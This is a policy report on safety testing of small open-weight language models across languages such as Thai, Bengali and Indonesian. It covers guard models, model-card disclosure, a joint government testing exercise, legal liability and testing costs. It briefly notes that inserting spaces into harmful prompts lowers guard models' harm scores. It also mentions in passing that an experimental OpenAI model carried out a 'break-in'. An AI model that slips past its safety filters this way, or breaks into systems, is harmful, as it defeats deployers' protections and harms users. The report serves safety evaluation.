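Tiny guards are riskier. Llama Guard 3 1B caught about 62% of harmful general prompts in Thai and 65% in Indonesian, but only 10% in Burmese. In Shan and colleagues' test, the same guard caught 45% of harmful prompts and, according to their figures, wrongly flagged about 46% of harmless ones, no better than chance. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the setup may matter as much as the guard. Tasawong and colleagues advise against guards of about half a billion parameters.

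A deployer can save memory by using the chat model as its own guard. Llama-3.1-8B caught 72% of harmful Thai prompts this way, about as many as Llama Guard 3 8B, but it raised more false alarms (21% versus 12%). A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may also fail to flag it when screening, so the two layers are especially likely to fail on the same requests.

Every check also adds delay. A prompt guard has to process the message before the model starts to answer. An answer guard can't judge the whole answer until it is finished, so the service must either make the user wait or show text that it may have to withdraw. On a single cheap server, the guard and the model also compete for the same processor.

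Users can't remove a guard that runs on the deployer's server, but they can try to get round it. Tasawong and colleagues found that inserting spaces into harmful prompts lowered guards' harm scores, though SEA-Guard's fell less than others'. Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave the guard out. Guards can therefore protect a clinic's patients, but not the targets of scams or hateful posts that someone writes with a private copy.

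## What developers disclose, who tests, and what the law requires

A team choosing a small model for a Bengali-language service will probably start by reading the model card and licence. Most cards list or count the languages the model can handle, but few give an unsafe-response rate for any of them. Developers usually leave measuring that rate to whoever uses the model.

### Languages listed and languages tested

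The table compares nine model families. "None" in the third column means that the model card has no safety results broken down by language.

| Model | Languages listed | Safety results by language | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 8, including Thai and Hindi | Some, for the 405-billion-parameter version | Testing each application; fine-tuning and controls for other languages |
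| Llama 4 Scout | 12, including Thai, Hindi and Indonesian | None | As above |
| Gemma 4 | Over 35 supported, over 140 in pretraining | None | Safeguards suited to the product |
| Qwen3 | 119 languages and dialects | None | All safety testing |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No list, but ability scores in 14 languages | None | Safeguards like those around OpenAI's own services |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23, including Indonesian and Hindi | None | Safety testing (the licence bars commercial use) |
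| Apertus | Over 1,000 in pretraining | None | Checking the model's answers |
| SEA-LION v3, Sahabat-AI | Several Southeast Asian languages | None | Safety fine-tuning |
| Typhoon 2 | Thai and English | None | Assessing the risks of each use |

In the Llama 3.1 card, which appears in NVIDIA's *llama 3 1 8b instruct nemo*, Meta implies that the model meets Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness in the supported languages. Meta strongly discourages developers from using the model in other languages unless they fine-tune it and add controls.

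*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some results by language, but for a version about 50 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one. When Llama Guard 3 checked both prompts and answers, unsafe answers fell by 86% in English, 71% in Hindi and 51% in Thai, while false refusals rose by 102%, 62% and 39% respectively. These are relative changes, so the 51% fall in Thai could be from about 2% to 1% or from about 20% to 10%. Checking only the answers looks like a better trade-off in Thai, where it cut unsafe answers by 39% and raised false refusals by 8%.

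Meta measured the ability of its small Llama 3.2 models in every supported language. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.4 in English and 44.5 in Thai on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model card has no similar table for safety. Meta expects the results of its cyberattack tests on the 405-billion-parameter model to apply to the small models too. That is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a smaller model can usually do less, but size doesn't predict refusals in the same way. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was less safe than the 70-billion-parameter one in MSafeTemp and safer in BanglaSafe.

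Meta recommends lighter safeguards, such as Llama Guard 3 1B, for phones and other devices with limited resources. In SEA-SafeguardBench, that model failed to flag most of the harmful prompts in Burmese.

A model card can also describe a different file from the one users download. AMead10's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ*, on Hugging Face, is a compressed copy of Meta's 3-billion-parameter model with Meta's card attached. It was downloaded about 16,000 times in a month. The card's test scores are for Meta's release, and nothing on the page shows whether compression changed the model's refusals.

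Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" for every size of Gemma 4 and large improvements over Gemma 3, but doesn't name the languages it tested. The safety results in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) are similarly general. Google tested the models without safety filters, which is appropriate because people will download them without filters. But the reported results don't establish whether violations are also minimal in Bengali, where Gemma-4-26B did badly on BanglaSafe's newspaper-style prompts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Google may have tested other kinds of request or not counted partial help as a violation.

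### Whether a list of languages protects anyone

A model is not necessarily safer in a language its developer supports. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama-3.1-8B includes Thai but not Indonesian or Bengali. In MSafeTemp, the model did worse in Thai than in Indonesian, and with localised prompts it did worst in Thai of the three languages.

Three languages are too few to settle the question, and Thai might have been even worse without Meta's work to support it. But a deployer who took the list as a safety ranking would have wrongly expected the model to be safer in Thai than in Indonesian.

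A model can also behave fairly well in languages its developer doesn't list. In *IndicSafe*, 79% of Llama 4's answers in 12 South Asian languages were labelled safe, and it rarely refused. Hindi is the only South Asian language that Meta lists for Llama 4. The 79% includes answers to harmless prompts, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

Meta's list of supported languages divides responsibility between the company and developers who adapt its models. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) puts use in unlisted languages out of scope, but lets developers fine-tune the model for those languages if they follow the licence and take responsibility for safety. Jacaranda Health's Swahili model and the Bengali TituLLMs are adaptations of this kind, since neither language was on Meta's list. People adapt models mostly because the original doesn't serve a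 language well, so those who most need an adapted model often have the fewest assurances from the original developer.

A short list of supported languages is still useful as a warning. A clinic in Dhaka that finds Bengali missing from Meta's list knows that Meta doesn't vouch for the model in that language. Qwen3's list of 119 languages includes Bengali, so the clinic gets no such warning, but the list includes no safety results either.

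Under Llama 4's licence, Meta provides the model "as is", accepts no liability for lost profits or indirect damages, and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable. If someone sues Meta over a clinic's use of the model, the clinic must cover the cost. Disputes go to courts in California. A small clinic in Jakarta, unlike a large company, probably can't negotiate other terms or buy insurance.

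Even Meta's practical advice may need local changes. In the card, Meta suggests a system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) that includes the words "do not refuse prompts about political and social issues". Meta wants to reduce needless refusals and lecturing. In Thailand, where the law prohibits insulting the monarchy, a company that copied the prompt unchanged could create a legal problem for itself or its users.

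### The joint exercise

Governments have started to test open models themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute led the multilingual exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The exercise covered ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests, then each institute labelled answers in one to three languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

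In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest overall. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the answers to jailbreaks were acceptable for at least one model. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm, so the choice of model mattered more there than the typical gap between Swahili and English.

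A deployer such as a Kenyan health service can't use that finding to choose a model, because the participants published the results as "Model A" and "Model B". They were mainly testing the method, and anonymity may make it easier for institutes to work with developers.

Vij and colleagues recommend that developers train and test on material written in the languages of the countries where they deploy, especially languages they officially support. They also recommend that testers adapt prompts to local culture, run each test several times and use more reviewers. Their main results came from a single run per language, though trial runs in English and Japanese were consistent.

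The exercise did not cover Bengali, Thai or Indonesian, and none of the four countries whose laws are discussed below took part. Malay is close to Indonesian, but the reviewers weren't judging Indonesian law or local scams. The prompts and software are public, so an institute in Jakarta could repeat the exercise and name the models.

### Which African languages are ready for a test

Such a test requires text in the language, translators, and models that can answer in it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether African languages meet these conditions. It was written for Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and funded by the industry group MLCommons.

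One paper ranked 58 languages by the amount of web text, translation quality, number of speakers, and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. It rated 15 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, "fully ready" for inclusion in safety benchmarks. Another 10, including Twi, were "mostly ready", and 33 were "emerging". It put nearly all other African languages in a fourth group that needs basic support first.

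A "fully ready" language is ready for testing, which doesn't mean that models are safe to use in it. Hausa and Yoruba are in the top group, even though small models have often misunderstood them. Small models are also much weaker in African languages generally. For example, on seven tasks that Azime and colleagues cite, Gemma-2-9B averaged 70.0 in English and 39.6 across 14 African languages.

Ranking languages this way is sensible if the aim is to produce usable benchmarks quickly, because testers learn little from a model that answers in gibberish. But the method favors languages that already have more resources, and the policy criterion can penalize speakers for their government's inaction. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a national AI policy. Uganda had none, and Ganda, one of its major languages, was classed as "emerging".

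Azime and colleagues also surveyed native speakers and local technologists. Most respondents had trouble finding online material in their languages, and most didn't know of any national AI strategy or investment. The researchers recommend that governments fund language work, that communities lead the collection of text, and that universities build the safety tests.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India's government announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including one to strengthen evaluation across languages and local settings. A company could meet that commitment without publishing any results by language. Published results would be more useful to deployers if they included the model, the language, the number of prompts, and the unsafe-response and over-refusal rates.

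### Small models under EU and Californian rules

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶.

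A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3.2's 3-billion-parameter model, with up to 9 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 3.21 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

This figure is about 1/58 of the EU's threshold and 1/580 of California's. It leaves out the compute for the larger models that Meta used to help train the small one, but the order of magnitude is clear. Both thresholds are aimed at models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in Bengali can fall far below them.

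The open-source exemption depends on the licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users. Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so it probably doesn't qualify. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit. Whether or not a small model is exempt, these rules don't require a safety test in every language its developer lists.

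Organizations that adapt an existing model will rarely take on a developer's duties under the EU rules. The guidelines suggest treating them as new providers if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The extra pretraining for Sahabat-AI's base model, including the SEA-LION stage, used about 250 billion tokens, or about 3% of the 8 trillion Google used for the original.

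### Duties in Indonesia, Thailand, Bangladesh and India

The EU and California don't regulate a clinic in Jakarta that serves only local patients. General consumer protection and negligence laws matter more there. The AI-specific documents in the table are guidance or drafts, each listed with the year it appeared.

| Country | General law | AI-specific document |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Consumer Protection Law (1999): businesses must compensate consumers for harm from their goods and services | Ministerial circular on AI ethics (guidance, 2023); national AI roadmap (draft, 2025) |
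| Thailand | Civil and Commercial Code, section 420: anyone who negligently and unlawfully injures another must compensate them | Principles for an AI law (draft, 2025) |
| Bangladesh | Consumer Rights Protection Act (2009): penalties for service providers whose negligence harms a customer's health or finances | National AI policy (draft, 2024) |
| India | Consumer Protection Act (2019): liability for makers, sellers and service providers | AI Governance Guidelines (voluntary, 2025) |

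These general laws don't use the terms developer, adapter and deployer, and it is uncertain how courts would apply the laws to a chatbot. The deployer is the easiest to sue because it is identifiable, has a local address and deals directly with the user. An adapter such as the firm in Jakarta is the next most likely target if it sold the model. A foreign developer that gave the weights away is much harder to sue.

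Indonesian law bars businesses from using standard terms to shift their responsibility onto consumers, and it makes the business prove that it wasn't at fault. A notice in the chat window saying that the clinic accepts no responsibility might therefore not protect it. Llama's licence also stops the clinic from recovering most of the cost from Meta. A record of tests in Indonesian would be one of the few pieces of evidence the clinic could offer in its defence.

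India's consumer law covers more of the supply chain, but it excludes services provided free of charge. A patient who pays for a consultation that includes a chatbot may have a claim that a user of a free health chatbot doesn't, even if both got the same wrong answer.

Indonesia, Thailand and India also have personal data laws, which bind whoever decides how to use the data, normally the deployer. These laws affect testing, because a clinic needs a lawful basis to read patients' messages, but they don't set a standard for how safe a model's answers must be.

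### Why nobody can recall the weights

A developer can't switch off weights that people have already downloaded, because the software that runs them doesn't need to contact the developer.

The Llama 4 and Gemma 4 licences don't let developers recall a model because of a safety flaw. Meta can end the Llama 4 licence of a user who breaks the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. A safety flaw is not a breach by the user, so it gives Meta no right to demand deletion. Google has even less power to recall Gemma 4, because its Apache 2.0 licence grants irrevocable copyright permission.

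Altered copies of a model spread the problem further, because correcting the original wouldn't correct them. Hugging Face's page for Gemma-4-E4B shows about 402,000 downloads in a month and lists 74 fine-tuned versions and 34 compressed ones.

Developers could at least warn users about failures discovered after release. Users must give their name, date of birth and organisation to download Llama 4 from Meta's page, so Meta could contact them about a serious flaw in how the model handles Thai. But people who get a copy elsewhere may never fill in the form. Apertus's developers provide a filter for personal data and advise users to download it again every six months. A similar download could include warnings about new failures, but it would reach only the deployers who choose to install it.

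### Who should pay for testing

Because a release can't be undone, there is a strong case for testing in every claimed language beforehand. The cost depends mostly on native speakers' time. Suppose a test has 400 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Adapting each one takes five minutes, and two speakers spend two minutes each on every answer:

- adapting the prompts: 600 × 5 minutes = 50 hours
- labelling the answers: 600 × 2 × 2 minutes = 40 hours

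At 90 hours per language, the work would take 1,080 hours for Llama 4's 12 languages and about 3,150 hours for Gemma 4's 35, or nearly two years for one person. Meta and Google can easily afford that. Qwen3's 119 languages would take one person about six years, which is still little for a company of Alibaba's size. A university group that trains on a thousand languages couldn't do it, and would struggle to find two qualified speakers for many of them.

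The strongest argument for making developers pay for safety testing is that it avoids duplication. If 100 deployers each test the same model in Bengali, they spend a total of 9,000 hours on work the developer could have done once in 90. Deployers would still need to test their own finished services, but they could start from the developer's results. Lucas and colleagues add that teams will rationally underinvest in smaller languages unless multilingual safety is a core requirement. Of the 207 safety studies they reviewed, 91.3% dealt only or mainly with English.

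A legal duty to test every language a developer claims to support could backfire, because the cheapest way to comply would be to claim fewer. Meta lists 12 supported languages for Llama 4, although the pretraining data covered 200. If Meta cut the list to three and dropped Thai, it would spend less on testing, but the model would write Thai just as well as before and people would go on using it in Thai.

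It is also unclear who should decide what counts as unsafe. Lucas and colleagues warn that at least 22 countries mandate automated content moderation, which governments can exploit for censorship. A compulsory test in Thai might check whether a model refuses to explain how to commit fraud, or whether it refuses to criticise the monarchy. Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to define the harms, but communities disagree too, and someone would have to choose who speaks for them.

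Supporters of open release point to what would be lost if testing costs kept models off the market. Hall describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model, after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop others from releasing similar models, and objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. These arguments are stronger against a ban on release than against a requirement to publish test results. Without open models, speakers of Bengali or Hausa could be left with no model they can use, because a closed service may cost too much or need an internet connection they don't have.

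Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. Even a perfect test of the weights wouldn't cover a clinic's instructions, guard model or staff. That is a good reason for deployers to test, but developers still need to test the weights, because only they can fix them for everyone.

Requiring disclosure before requiring tests would avoid much of the conflict. A developer would publish a table with a row for each language it lists, giving the unsafe-response rate, the over-refusal rate and the number of prompts, or "not tested". A small team could mark most rows "not tested" with almost no work. A large company would be embarrassed to do the same for a language with 230 million speakers. Public institutes could spend their own testing money on the untested languages.
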